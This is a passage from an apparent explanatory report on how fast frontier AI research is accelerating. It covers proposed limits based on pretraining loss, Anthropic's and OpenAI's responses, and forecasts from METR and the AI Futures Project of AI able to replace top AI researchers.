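Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company can make large gains that don't appear in its loss curve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of this gain, which OpenAI made in 2024, came from reinforcement learning.

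### Limits that move the compute elsewhere

Companies can also slow their own research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning because of safety concerns and moved the compute to other models. The pause delayed the work it covered, but it probably slowed the company's research as a whole less, because the chips kept running.

Pachocki has proposed more formal limits, under which each company would agree not to train past a certain pretraining loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss alone.

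Companies stopped at the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI shifted compute to it during its pause. They could also use the wait to find better training methods. If they then lifted the limit, progress might jump, as gw thinks it did when OpenAI fixed its pretraining.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The compute data would help settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli if it separated research from training and went back to before October 2025.

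### Two forecasts

Researchers who expect the acceleration to continue shortened their forecasts after METR's assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Cotra calculates that, by naive extrapolation, AI would reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The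 forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so they share that estimate's weaknesses. For instance, if research compute supplied nearly half of the speedup, the pace can keep rising only if compute also keeps growing unusually fast.

Nathan Lambert, whose essay on "lossy self-improvement" came before METR's assessment, expects duplicated work and limited human attention to keep progress close to a straight line. A doubling of the pace is faster than this view suggests, unless the doubling came mostly from a new training method. The argument on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises that possibility, because each company's scores rose along a roughly straight line before its one speedup and along a steeper one afterwards.

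METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on the pace rising to well over twice the old rate during 2027. The sceptical forecast is that Anthropic's scores will keep rising at about the same rate as since October 2025.
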